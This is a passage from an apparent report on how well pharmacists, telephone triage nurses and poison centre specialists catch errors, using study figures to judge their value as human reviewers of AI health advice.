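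Missing information can't explain most of these failures. Reporters presented the two prescriptions together or a couple of days apart, so the pharmacy should have had what it needed in its own records. Most pharmacies also had software to flag interactions. The test covered only one region and five especially dangerous pairs, and a pharmacist might take more care with a regular customer than with a stranger. But the two professors said pharmacists should easily catch these interactions, so pharmacists may miss lesser-known ones more often.

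Picayune Item's *Don't rely on pharmacies to catch drug interactions, part 1* describes an older test with a similar result. In 1996, U.S. News & World Report sent reporters to pharmacies in seven cities, and well over half gave no warning. After the Tribune's article, CVS, Walgreens and Wal-Mart promised changes that included training for 123,000 pharmacists and technicians. Someone would have to repeat the test to find out whether the changes raised the catch rate.

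### Speed and staffing

Roe and colleagues suspected that pharmacists were working too fast. Several pharmacists at large chains described assembly-line conditions, and CVS ranked its pharmacies partly on prompt service. In a 2012 survey of 673 pharmacists by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, nearly two-thirds worked at stores that tracked how long prescriptions took to fill.

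Pharmacists have little time to check each prescription. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 1,215 prescriptions a week for a US community pharmacy in 2022. With one pharmacist on duty for 60 hours a week, that is about one every three minutes. The paper also cites estimates that pharmacists spend 30% to 48% of their time verifying medicines. The junior pharmacists in Shanghai needed 2.33 minutes for the prescription review alone.

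It is much less clear how many errors this pressure causes. The hospital dispensary in *The road to safer dispensing* had its highest error rates in two of its busier months, but those months seem to have been only slightly busier than average, and the dispensary had just 106 errors in the whole year. The American Public Health Association said in a 2024 policy statement that nobody clearly understands how far staffing affects dispensing errors. A heavy workload probably lowers the catch rate, but these sources do not show by how much.

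### When an AI helps to check the pills

Lester and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested what pharmacists do with AI advice that is sometimes wrong. Their AI identifies pills from a photograph of the filled bottle. They had 30 pharmacists each do 200 mock checks, half with the AI's help. In each check, the pharmacist saw a reference picture of the right medicine beside a photograph of the bottle and clicked "accept" or "reject". In each block of 100 checks, 24 bottles held the wrong medicine.

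The AI normally identifies more than 98% of pills correctly, but the researchers deliberately included many of its mistakes, so its advice was right only 79% of the time. Half of the pharmacists saw its assessment of the pill's features, such as colour and imprint, and the other half also saw a chart of its confidence. In the table, the figures for all bottles with AI help combine the published results, weighted by the number of checks of each kind.

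| | No AI | AI verdict | AI verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine stopped, when the AI advised rejecting it | n/a | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong medicine stopped, when the AI advised accepting it | n/a | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrong medicine stopped, all bottles | 81.2% | 91% | 95% |
| Right medicine rejected, when the AI advised accepting it | n/a | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Right medicine rejected, when the AI advised rejecting it | n/a | 18.8% | 13.8% |
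| Right medicine rejected, all bottles | 5.4% | 5% | 8% |

Even this error-prone AI raised the catch rate from 81% to more than 90%. But the pharmacists without AI checked a different set of images, which may have been unusually hard, or the pharmacists themselves may have been unusually weak. *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model* (2021) cites an earlier simulation in which people without AI caught between 88.2% and 94.2% of wrongly filled medicines.

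The second row is the most relevant to a checkpoint on AI advice, because there the AI approved the wrong medicine and only the pharmacist could catch the error. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's confidence safeguards against this error. The evidence is thin, because each pharmacist saw only two such bottles. The 76.7% is 23 decisions out of 30 and the 83.3% is 25 out of 30, a difference of two decisions. These numbers also don't show that the AI's wrong approvals made pharmacists worse than they were without help. The evidence for the increase in false alarms is much stronger, with 240 decisions in each group. When the AI wrongly objected to the right medicine, pharmacists rejected that medicine about three times as often as they did without AI. In a real pharmacy, this would usually mean a second look and some waiting.

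Checking pills is also easier than reviewing most health advice, because the pharmacist can compare them with a reference picture on the screen. A nurse who reads a chatbot's advice about chest pain has no such reference. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, used webcams to track pharmacists' eyes during the same task. About a fifth to a quarter of their fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) fell on the AI's advice, but they looked mainly at the photograph of the filled bottle. Bad advice made them look longer at the pictures.

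The experiment also made errors far more common than they are in practice. If one bottle in a hundred is wrong and the AI catches nearly all of those, it will approve a wrong bottle so rarely that the pharmacist may stop looking for one. The mock checks can't show how often pharmacists would stop looking.

A later Michigan experiment varied when pharmacists saw the AI's advice. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) had 50 pharmacists work both with advice visible from the start and with advice that appeared only after they had decided, and only if the AI disagreed. The second arrangement makes the pharmacist's first decision an independent check. The paper reports the pharmacists' trust in the AI, not their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, a wrong AI prediction changed trust by about 16 points on average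 and a correct one by only 3. When the AI rejected the right medicine, trust fell further if the rejection appeared after the pharmacist's decision.

A system that warns only when the pharmacist and the AI disagree will also miss any mistake they both make. This may happen fairly often, because in 93% of its wrong predictions the AI confused pills of the same colour and shape, which people are also likely to mix up.

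### What the law requires

US law makes part of the prescription check compulsory. The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 (OBRA 90) covers patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Before supplying a medicine, the pharmacist must screen for duplicate treatment, conflicts with the patient's illnesses, interactions, a wrong dose or duration, allergies, and abuse or misuse. The pharmacist must also make a reasonable effort to record the patient's conditions, allergies and medicines, and offer counselling, which the patient can decline. Most states have extended the counselling rules to other patients, but the details vary. According to CJR, some states only require the pharmacist to ask whether the patient has questions. A patient who doesn't know that clarithromycin interacts with simvastatin is unlikely to ask about it.

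These rules took effect in 1993, before the U.S. News and Tribune tests. Illinois law also required pharmacies to check for interactions when the Tribune's reporters visited. Requiring pharmacies to check evidently does not guarantee that they catch a high share of interactions.

The duty is stricter for controlled drugs such as opioids. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 1306.04, makes the prescriber responsible for proper prescribing but gives the pharmacist a "corresponding responsibility". A pharmacist who knowingly fills a prescription with no legitimate medical purpose faces penalties along with the person who issued it.

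Whether a patient can sue over a missing warning depends on state law. Many US courts have treated warnings as the doctor's job, with limited exceptions. In Happel v. Wal-Mart (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy had a duty to warn a patient or her doctor because it knew about her drug allergies and knew that the prescribed painkiller was dangerous for people with them. This duty depends on what the pharmacy knows, so on its own it gives a pharmacy little reason to ask questions.

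Correa v. Schoeck (2018) concerned a young woman with epilepsy who died after a seizure. She had been unable to get her medicine because her insurer refused to pay for it until her doctor sent in an authorisation form. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the pharmacy had a limited duty to take reasonable steps to tell both her and her doctor each time the form was needed. Any checkpoint that can hold up treatment can similarly lead to harm if nobody knows that a patient's case has stopped.

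Under the UK's Medicines Act 1968, even an accidental dispensing error could be a crime, which gave pharmacists a reason to keep quiet about mistakes. Since 2018, pharmacy professionals in registered pharmacies have had a defence if they made the error unknowingly while acting professionally and, once they learned of it, took reasonable steps to tell the patient promptly. The government extended the defence to hospitals and some other settings in 2022. Patients can still sue for compensation, and regulators can still discipline the pharmacist.

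### What helps the check work

A pharmacist can catch errors that can't be found from the prescription alone, because the pharmacy keeps its own records. The prescription for clarithromycin looks normal until someone sees that the patient also takes simvastatin. The Shanghai AI checked each prescription without information on the patient's allergies, earlier medicines or kidney function. Chatbots that fail to ask about medical history lack the same information. But pharmacy records help only if someone uses them, and the Tribune's reporters found that pharmacies rarely asked them what else they were taking. The records may also leave out medicines from another pharmacy. Finland reduces this problem with national databases that doctors and pharmacists share.

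The pharmacist also has the authority to refuse. An objection has an immediate effect because the medicine stays behind the counter until someone releases it. In Illinois, a pharmacist who detects a serious interaction must contact the prescriber to check whether the order is correct. Some refusals do not stop the drugs from being supplied. At the intravenous drug centre that Chen and colleagues studied, pharmacists would not mix a prescription they had rejected, but they sent the unmixed drugs and the label to the ward if the doctor insisted.

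Pharmacists also know what to look for. OBRA 90 gives them a list of things to check in the prescription. For the pills, pharmacists in *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* (Zheng, Rowell and colleagues, 2023) described a mental checklist that includes the product code, imprint, colour, shape, size, quantity and label. A machine can take over any check that requires only a simple comparison, as the Finnish scanners did.

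Free-text health advice has no such list, so a service that wants a nurse to review it would have to write one. For advice about a painkiller, the nurse might check whether the AI asked about other medicines, allergies, kidney disease and pregnancy. A supervisor could also use the list to decide which errors to seed. The Tribune could run its test because every pharmacist was supposed to look for interactions, and because experts agreed in advance which drug pairs should trigger a warning.

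## Triage nurses: how well people judge urgency by telephone

A telephone triage nurse has a few minutes to decide whether someone needs an ambulance, an appointment or only advice. Unlike a pharmacist, who can compare a prescription with stored records, she has little besides what the caller tells her. People now ask chatbots to make the same judgement, so her error rate is a useful benchmark for AI triage. It also limits how much she could correct as a reviewer.

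### How a triage call works

Suppose a father rings an out-of-hours service because his five-year-old son has vomited, and asks whether to give the boy paracetamol. The nurse finds out where they are, in case she has to send help, and asks how the boy is behaving and breathing. If nothing suggests immediate danger, she works through a protocol for vomiting. She asks how often he has vomited, whether he is drinking and passing urine, whether he has a fever, rash or headache, and whether he has recently hit his head. Many services build the protocol into software that prompts the nurse with questions and suggests an urgency level.

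The answers lead to an urgency level, such as an ambulance, a visit within a few hours, an appointment the next day or care at home. If the boy stays at home, the nurse tells his father how to look after him and which changes to ring back about. Triage staff call this last part safety-net advice. Haimi and Wheeler (2024), in *Safety in Teletriage by Nurses and Physicians*, say such a call lasts two to ten minutes.

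### Why the accuracy figures differ so much

A systematic review of out-of-hours care by Huibers and colleagues (2011) found triage safe in 97% of all contacts, 89% of urgent ones and 46% of high-risk ones. Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022) repeat these figures in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*. The 46% comes from studies in which researchers posed as patients with highly urgent problems. The 97% comes from real callers, and because most of them were not seriously ill, a service can be safe for nearly all callers and still miss many of the seriously ill ones.

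*Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* followed 40,261 people who contacted NHS 111, England's urgent care line. The service directed 24,335 of them to self-care or a non-urgent assessment, and 310 of those died or needed organ support within 30 days. They were about 1% of the people given low-urgency advice, but 26% of all 1,200 people who died or needed organ support. If advice counts as "safe" when the caller avoids both outcomes, telling everyone to stay at home would have been safe for 97% of callers. Some of the 310 probably became seriously ill only after the call.

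Reviews also disagree about how often ordinary calls are under-triaged. In *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone triage*, Vainio, Soininen and colleagues (2024) report that about 10% of contacts are potentially unsafe because of under-triage. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which nurses underestimated the urgency for 19% of patients. Some of these studies compare the nurse's decision with an expert's and others with what happened to the patient, so their error rates can't be compared directly.

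The vomiting boy is one of seven cases that Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008) used to test 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*. Trained callers posing as patients or parents rang each centre three times with each case, making 357 calls in total, and no centre realised the callers were acting. Six of the cases formed three pairs, and the two cases in each pair differed in a single answer. In one version the boy had not hit his head, and self-care was enough. In the other he had fallen that afternoon and had a swelling on the back of his head, so a doctor needed to see him that evening. The caller mentioned the fall only if the call handler asked about a head injury.

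The call handlers chose the appropriate level of care in 58% of calls. A centre that recommended self-care to every caller would have scored 57%, because four of the seven cases needed nothing more. The handlers got nearly all the calls about those four cases right, but they recommended a visit the same evening in only 17 of the 153 calls that required one. They recommended it in only one of the 51 calls about the boy with the head injury.

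On average, the handlers asked 21% of the questions that a panel of general practitioners (GPs) had judged obligatory. The centre that asked the most, 42%, still chose the appropriate level in only 52% of its calls. Doctors also misjudged answers they had. GPs rang back six of the callers who had a fever and had mentioned taking malaria tablets, and gave self-care advice to four whom they should have seen that evening.

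These calls are about 20 years old, and the researchers chose cases in which the danger was hidden. Derkx and colleagues cite evidence that handlers respond accurately to very urgent cases, but the 46% in the systematic review suggests that they don't always do so.

Experts who listen to real calls find fewer errors. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), a panel of 24 physicians rated 1,294 recorded calls from two Danish services without being told the professions of the people who had answered.

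| | Nurses with decision software | GPs | Physicians from other specialities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically relevant under-triage | 3.7% | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| Clinically relevant over-triage | 9.1% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Average length of call | 4 min 44 s | 2 min 57 s | 4 min 1 s |

The nurses under-triaged half as often as the GPs and over-triaged twice as often. Factors other than training may explain these differences. The nurses had to use decision software that the GPs did not have, spent longer on each call, and could pass a call to a physician. The two services also covered different regions.

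The method is also limited because only one physician rated each call, using only the recording. If a nurse never asked the father about a head injury, the physician would notice the missing question but would not learn that the boy had fallen. The Danish rates may therefore be too low, while the Dutch rates come from deliberately difficult cases.

### NHS 111 and its clinical recheck

In England, health advisers without clinical training answer most calls to the NHS 111 telephone triage service and ask the caller questions from software called NHS Pathways. A nurse, paramedic or other clinician then speaks to some callers. According to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026), the service answered 18.6 million calls in the year to March 2026, and clinicians assessed 45% of those that went through triage. The final advice was an ambulance in 12% of cases, a major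 emergency department in 7%, primary care in 43% and self-care in 9%.

An adviser who follows software is in roughly the position of an AI triage tool, so a nurse's reassessment of the adviser's calls is the nearest large-scale example of a nurse checking such a tool. *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* (Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, 2023) examined 98,946 calls that advisers had passed to urgent care providers, where nurses assessed the callers again with different software. The nurses lowered the urgency in 74% of calls, raised it in 12% and left it unchanged in 15%. Of the calls that advisers had marked as needing care within an hour, the nurses downgraded 92% and moved 17% to self-care.

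A follow-up study, *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025), linked the same calls to hospital records for the next 24 hours. The last two rows of the table cover patients who went to an emergency department where staff recorded their urgency.

| | After the adviser | After the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Calls marked as needing care within two hours | 70,428 | 19,984 |
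| Share of those patients who went to an emergency department | 21% | 46% |
| Share of those patients whom a hospital admitted | 9% | 18% |
| Patients rated "immediate" or "very urgent" on arrival who had been given a level slower than six hours | 5% | 16% |
| Patients rated "standard" or "non-urgent" on arrival who had been given a level slower than six hours | 8% | 25% |

The nurses were much better at recognising people who could wait, but they also under-triaged more of the seriously ill. Among about 3,000 patients whom hospital staff rated immediate or very urgent, the advisers had given 159 a level slower than six hours, and the nurses gave 493 such a level. The nurses also reduced the number of calls in the most urgent group, which had a two-hour deadline, by about 50,000. They under-triaged one additional seriously ill patient for every 150 calls they removed from that group.

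Sexton and colleagues (2025) conclude that nurses generally downgrade calls without risking patient safety. This is a fair conclusion across all calls, since only 1.7% met either of their definitions of potential under-triage. The results are less reassuring for the 7,931 patients who were admitted to hospital, 19% of whom the nurses had judged to be non-urgent. Not all of these judgments were mistakes. Nearly two-thirds of these patients went home within a day, some probably worsened after the call, and the nurse may have booked others an appointment at which a doctor recognised the problem.

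The strongest predictors of potential under-triage were the urgent care provider and the individual clinician. All the clinicians used the same software. Yet after adjusting for symptoms, age and time of day, the odds of having given a low urgency level to a patient who was later admitted differed about 16-fold across the range of clinicians. A service that uses nurses to check an AI's advice should therefore expect the quality of the checks to depend on who is on shift, and should measure each nurse's performance.

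These figures leave out callers whom advisers sent straight to emergency care, about 24% of the total. NHS England tracks a separate recheck for some of them. Its *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection Specification 2026-27* (2026) tells services to count the callers who initially get a lower-priority ambulance (Category 3 or 4) or advice to attend an emergency treatment centre, those who speak to a clinician, and those whose outcome the clinician changes. A call counts even if a clinician answered it from the start, so the totals mix second opinions with single assessments. Since April 2026, services have also recorded where downgraded callers go, including how many end up with self-care. None of these items records what happened to the patient afterwards.

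In a 2015 study by Anderson and Roland, GPs reviewed NHS 111 calls and downgraded 73% of the advice to attend an emergency department (cited in Lewis, Simpson and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*). The effect was much smaller for Category 2 calls to 999, which are more urgent. HSJ, a trade journal for health service managers, reported that clinicians' checks reduced ambulance journeys by 4% in a pilot and that NHS England knew of no adverse incidents. An absence of known incidents is weaker evidence than linked hospital records, so the safety of cancelling ambulances is less certain than that of the nurses' other downgrades.

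Ambulance trusts in the Category 2 pilot handled the wait for a reviewer in two ways. Three trusts sent an ambulance as soon as one was available, even if a clinician had not finished the check. The West Midlands trust held some ambulances back for up to 23 minutes to allow time for the check. Sending an ambulance without waiting protects the patient if the reviewer is slow, but it saves fewer journeys.

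A selective recheck also misses callers who get low-urgency advice and never speak to a clinician. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* covers 3.6 million calls about adults between 2013 and 2017, with and without a clinician's input. About 320,000 patients went to an emergency department even though NHS 111 had advised something less urgent. Hospitals admitted 39% of them, compared with 38% of patients who went after high-urgency advice. The patients who ignored the low-urgency advice were presumably sicker than those who followed it, but many were evidently right to go.

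More checking can duplicate work, so NHS policy does not always favour it. Under the *Ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2026), services should ensure that each patient has only one clinical assessment wherever possible.

### Do nurses and AI miss the same patients?

A nurse can correct an AI's under-triage only if she recognises the emergencies it misses. If both miss the same emergencies, her review adds delay and false reassurance. The best test would be to have an AI and nurses who had not seen its answers triage the same patients, then count the emergencies that both missed. None of the telephone studies above did this.

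In their review, Nguyen and colleagues cite one comparison from a hospital emergency department, where nurses also assessed patients who used a digital self-triage tool. The tool was more sensitive to serious conditions than the nurses were, but it over-triaged more often. The tool predates current chatbots, and the nurses saw the patients in person rather than assessing them by telephone. Some of the review's authors worked for companies that make digital triage tools.

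Error rates from separate studies can't show whether nurses or AI models judge urgency better. The English nurses' 16% error rate for seriously ill patients falls within the range of the later models on written emergencies, but those models received the facts in writing, while the nurses had to get them from a worried caller. The two groups also used different urgency scales. Still, the nurses' error rates are too high to treat a telephone nurse as a near-perfect reference for marking an AI.

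Most of ChatGPT Health's misses were cases of a worsening asthma attack. The English nurses seem relatively good with breathing problems, which may be partly because they can hear someone struggling for breath. They were more likely to raise the urgency for breathlessness than for abdominal pain, and among patients who were later admitted, their odds of potential under-triage were 42% lower for breathlessness. For such patients, a nurse on the telephone could plausibly catch errors that a text-based AI makes.

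The overlap is probably larger for patients who cannot describe their own symptoms. Children under five accounted for 28% of the admitted patients whom the English nurses had judged non-urgent. *Factors associated with undertriage in patients* (Inokuchi, Jin and colleagues, 2021) studied a Tokyo service whose nurses sent doctors to patients' homes. The doctors visited 19,759 people whom the nurses had judged to need a hospital within one to six hours, and found that 263 (1.3%) needed an ambulance and 46% needed only over-the-counter medicine. When the researchers compared the 263 with patients whom the nurses had triaged correctly, dementia and diabetes each roughly doubled the odds of under-triage, and people aged 75 or over had about 15 times the odds of children under 16.

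Inokuchi and colleagues suggest that patients with dementia or a past stroke may not report their symptoms well. An AI would depend on the same incomplete account, so a nurse who reads that account later may well make the same mistake. The Tokyo data also don't cover the patients whom nurses told to stay at home, because the doctors did not visit them.

### A triage nurse's legal duties

Telephone triage is nursing practice, so nurses need a licence to do it. In the United States, the licence normally has to be valid in the state where the patient is. Most states belong to the Nurse Licensure Compact, which lets a nurse with a multistate licence from one member state work with patients in the others. State law also sets nurses' scope of practice. They can generally assess symptoms, judge urgency and give advice under an approved protocol, but they can't diagnose or prescribe as a doctor would.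 In the UK, nurses must register with the Nursing and Midwifery Council, which can remove them. NHS 111's health advisers have no such professional registration.

The standard of care is what a reasonably competent nurse would do in the same circumstances. Because a telephone nurse can't see the patient, she is expected to ask about what she would otherwise observe. Following the protocol helps her defence, but it may not be enough if the caller's answers clearly warranted more. Haimi and Wheeler describe US telephone triage as underregulated and write that it still lacks standards for the experience, qualifications and training of the people who do it. Without those standards, expert witnesses have more to dispute after something goes wrong.

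Employers are generally liable for their nurses' negligence at work. In Shannon v. McNulty (1998), a pregnant woman with abdominal pain repeatedly rang the advice line of her health maintenance organisation, a type of US insurer that also arranges care. She told the nurses that her obstetrician was not responding to her worsening symptoms, and they advised her to ring him again. Her baby was born prematurely and died two days later. The trial judge dismissed the claim against the insurer, but the Pennsylvania Superior Court reversed that decision. It held that a jury could find the insurer liable both for its nurses' negligence and for its own failure to oversee the service.

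A health service's duty of care extends to what staff without clinical training tell patients. In Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust (2018), a receptionist at an emergency department told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours, when a triage nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He left after 19 minutes, collapsed at home and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held the trust liable for the misleading information. The case arose at a hospital desk, but telephone services also tell patients how long they can expect to wait.

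### What a nurse adds, and what a summary removes

A nurse who speaks to the caller can ask questions the AI did not. But the Dutch call handlers were also free to ask anything, and they left out most of the obligatory questions, so a service would have to check that its nurses ask the questions on their list.

A telephone nurse also hears things that a typed message leaves out. Haimi and Wheeler describe how telephone nurses depend on sound and verbal cues instead of visual ones. A parent might type that a child is "a bit wheezy", but a nurse who asks to speak to the child could notice that he can't finish a sentence. In the Danish recordings, nurses were about a third less likely than GPs to do poorly at asking to speak to the patient.

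People may also be more willing to follow a clinician's advice. Lewis and colleagues studied 972,221 NHS 111 calls about children and found that clinical advisers recommended care at home in 31% of their calls, compared with 0.9% for advisers without clinical training. Among families given that advice, those who had spoken to a clinician had 36% lower odds of going to an emergency department within two days. Those who did go were not clearly more likely to be admitted. The comparison is imperfect because non-clinical staff usually took the call first and may have passed on children who seemed suitable for care at home. Still, the result suggests that talking to a clinician can make people more likely to follow correct advice, a benefit they would not get if the clinician only reviewed the AI's text.

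Finally, a nurse can ring back. An urgency level is partly a prediction about the next few hours, and a second call can reveal that a patient has got worse. Calling back requires staff to be available at the right time. NHS England counts how many callers need to speak to a clinician within 20 minutes and how many get a transfer or a call back within that time. An AI service that promises a nurse's call should keep the same two counts.

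Much of this is lost if the nurse only reads a summary. For the vomiting boy, an AI might write: "Age 5, vomited three times, drinking normally, no fever or rash, slight headache. Advised self-care." The summary would be the same whether the father had said there was no fall or the AI had never asked. Speed may make this worse, because a nurse can approve a short summary in seconds. In the English data, calls shorter than five minutes had 66% higher odds of ending in potential under-triage, measured by later admission, than calls of 10 to 15 minutes.

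A safer summary would mark each required question as "yes", "no", "caller doesn't know" or "not asked". The nurse would also need the whole conversation, the caller's telephone number and enough time to ring them whenever a missing answer could change the urgency.

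## Poison centres: automated advice with specialists behind it

Poison centres triage possible poisonings by telephone. Since the end of 2014, people in the United States have also been able to use an automated poison centre tool, which handles simple cases and directs everyone else to phone a specialist. An AI health service that relies on escalation would work in much the same way, so figures on which cases these tools handle and which they refer are useful to anyone designing one.

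### Who answers and what they ask

Suppose the parent of the toddler who swallowed two tablets rings the US Poison Help line, which connects callers to one of 53 accredited centres. A specialist in poison information answers, usually a nurse or pharmacist with extra training in toxicology. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Forging a Poison Prevention and Control System* (2004), specialists had to spend 2,000 hours on the telephones and answer 2,000 calls before they could seek certification. A medical toxicologist, a doctor who specialises in poisoning, was always available by telephone as backup.

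The specialist asks about the medicine, the dose, the timing, the child's weight and how she is now. Koh, Wise and colleagues (2025), in *Tele-triaging*, interviewed 12 specialists at Australia's largest poison centre, in New South Wales. The specialists look up the dose at which guidelines recommend hospital, but don't rely on it alone. They refer patients sooner if the substance is an opioid, insulin or a sedative. They also ask how far away the hospital is and who can watch the patient. One specialist pointed out that a care home may have no registered nurse on duty overnight.

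The specialist decides alone when the risk is clear. Otherwise, she asks a colleague, brings in a toxicologist or arranges to ring back. Unlike the English nurses who recheck NHS 111 calls, the Australian specialists have no decision software. An earlier audit at the same centre found that patients with similar exposures received different advice. The specialists attributed this to differences in patients' circumstances, and they may be right. But staff recorded those circumstances inconsistently, and on a busy shift one specialist had 30 calls to write up afterwards from brief notes. An auditor could not always tell from the records whether a difference in advice was justified.

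A follow-up, like a triage nurse's second call, can reveal a mistake in time to correct it, for instance if the parent has since found one of the tablets under the sofa. The centre also learns how its first judgement turned out. In the RAND study *Poisoning Prevention, Treatment, and Detection as Public Health Investments*, Metz, Marsolais and colleagues (2026) collected figures from seven centres that offer text messaging or online chat as well as telephone calls. Cases that began with a call averaged 1.6 follow-ups, compared with 1.1 for text and 0.8 for chat.

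Typing was also slower. The first contact took 10.8 minutes by telephone, 13.5 by chat and 16.7 by text, and specialists moved 11% of text conversations and 14% of chats to a call. Fewer than 3,500 conversations began in writing, and the centres were still trying out the service, but a company that wants its reviewers to type to patients will probably need a telephone line as well.

### How well specialists predict severity

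*Specialist discrimination of toxic exposure severity at a poison control center* (2009) compared the severity that specialists predicted during the first call with the outcome they recorded when they closed the case. It covered 22,576 cases at one centre. The area under the curve was 0.94, which means that if you picked one more severe and one less severe case at random, the specialist would have rated the more severe one higher about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

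The specialists were much worse at recognising the most serious cases. Their sensitivity for major effects was 0.62, so they missed 38% of the patients who had one. They missed 32% of those whose effects were moderate or worse. This is compatible with the earlier result because serious poisonings are rare. If a specialist predicts a moderate effect and the patient then has a major one, the specialist has missed the major effect but still ranked that patient above the many callers with trivial exposures.

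Specialists can give the right advice even when their prediction is wrong, because they may expect a mild outcome and still send someone to hospital in case a worse one occurs. In the New South Wales audit, more than half of the older adults whom specialists referred to hospital had no symptoms at the time of the call. The share of dangerous cases that poison centres send to hospital could therefore be considerably higher than 62%. The study behind that figure also left out cases without follow-up, and the specialists themselves recorded the outcomes. Still, it shows that an experienced person with the caller on the line often can't tell how bad a poisoning will become, which is a good reason to ring back.

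### How many hospital visits they prevent

Poison centres almost certainly prevent many needless hospital visits, but the number is uncertain. US centres managed nearly 1.4 million people outside health facilities in 2023. Metz and colleagues averaged nine studies of what callers would have done without a poison centre and estimated that 45% would have gone to an emergency department. At that rate, the centres prevent roughly 620,000 visits a year, which would have cost $825 million.

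The nine results ranged from 22% to 70%, so the true number could be 50% lower or 50% higher. Most of the studies asked callers a hypothetical question, and people may not do what they say they would. The emergency figure also includes some callers who said they would visit a "health care provider", which may not mean a hospital. America's Poison Centers, the centres' national association, paid for the RAND report, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies they used were written by people with a stake in the result. Their headline figure of $16.77 in benefits per dollar spent depends on further assumptions, including shorter hospital stays, for which they rate the evidence on costs as mixed.

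Rutgers' *Calling the Poison Center Could Prevent Many ER Visits For Young Kids* describes a New Jersey study of families who had not rung first. Two toxicologists independently reviewed 348 emergency department visits by children under six, using only information a parent could have given by telephone. They judged that 38% of the children definitely did not need to be there and another 27% probably did not. This avoids the hypothetical question, but it relies on the toxicologists' judgement, and some parents would have gone to hospital whatever the specialist said. The sample also came from cases that emergency departments had reported to the poison centre. Hospitals may not report the most trivial ones, in which case the true share of needless visits would be higher.

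All of this evidence is about over-triage, so it doesn't show how often specialists keep someone at home who needed treatment. In 2004, the Institute of Medicine found essentially no data on whether poison centres reduced illness or deaths. Metz and colleagues found only one study of whether consulting a centre affects deaths. It covered a single state and found no clear effect, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

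### The specialists' legal position

America's Poison Centers accredits the centres and runs the specialists' certification exam. The Institute of Medicine noted in 2004 that centres had to join the association to be certified, so the body that judged them also represented them. It suggested that certification by an independent organisation would be more usual. Accreditation affects a centre's income because federal grants go to accredited centres. In 2004, accreditation required a toxicologist as medical director and a quality programme that focused on high-risk, common or problem-prone cases, which is a form of sampling audit.

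Even with accreditation, the nurses and pharmacists who answer the calls remain accountable to their own licensing boards. Eighteen states and territories rely on a centre in another state, so the licensing rules for telephone nursing across state lines affect many of the nurses.

As with telephone nurses, a caller harmed by careless advice would normally sue the specialist's employer, either the centre itself or the hospital or university that runs it. State immunity can limit such claims when a public body runs the centre. Florida law goes further by treating its regional poison centres and their employees as agents of the state health department, which caps damages and generally protects specialists from being sued personally unless they acted in bad faith or with reckless disregard for safety. Elsewhere, liability depends on state law and on who owns the centre. A private AI company that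 sends its users to a poison centre would not ordinarily share the centre's immunity.

### webPOISONCONTROL's first year

The National Capital Poison Center in Washington, DC, launched webPOISONCONTROL as a free public website in December 2014. It uses rules that toxicologists wrote for more than 1,200 ingredients, not a language model. Each rule sets a dose, adjusted for age or weight, above which the user should get help. The same entries always lead to the same advice, and a toxicologist can look up the rule behind it.

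In the original version, the user first had to confirm that the patient was between six months and 79 years old, had no symptoms or serious illness, was not pregnant or suicidal, and had swallowed only one substance. The user then entered the product, the amount, the time and, if necessary, the patient's weight. For the toddler's tablets, the program would calculate the dose and tell the parent to stay at home, go to an emergency department or ring a poison centre. Many rules set a lower threshold for referral for the public than for specialists using the same program, so the website refers some people whom a specialist would keep at home.

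*webPOISONCONTROL* (2016), an evaluation by the tool's owner, covers the first 9,256 cases, three-quarters of which involved children under six. The program told 73.3% of users to stay at home, 2.1% to go to an emergency department and 24.5% to ring a specialist. Toxicologists reviewed every case daily and found that the program had applied its rules correctly each time. But they saw only what users had typed, so they could not have known if a parent had misread the label.

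Follow-up was the main check on whether the advice to stay at home had been safe. Of the 6,787 people who received it, 2,118 (31.2%) reported back through the website. Most had no symptoms, 29 had moderate effects and none had a major effect or died. Fourteen went to an emergency department, and two of them were admitted to hospital: an eight-year-old with a racing heart after taking an ADHD medicine, and an adult with high blood pressure after taking thyroid hormone. In 26 cases, the program changed its advice when the user reported back.

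These results are good for the people who replied, but the outcomes of the other 4,669 cases are unknown. Even if those cases were typical, finding no major effects in 2,118 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 700, which would mean up to six or seven major effects among those who did not reply. They may not have been typical, since a parent whose child is in hospital has little reason to fill in a web form. Telephone centres did no better, following up 30% of similar cases in early 2015.

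Escalation also had a gap, because the website told people to ring a specialist but did not connect them. The evaluators did not know how many of the 2,272 people it referred to a specialist ended up at home and how many in hospital. Some users were evidently reluctant to ring. Although the website displayed the telephone number prominently, nearly 8% entered their case again with a slightly different dose or other detail, apparently to see whether the advice would change. Connecting users directly to a specialist would probably lose fewer of them than displaying a number.

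### The comparison on 800 low-risk cases

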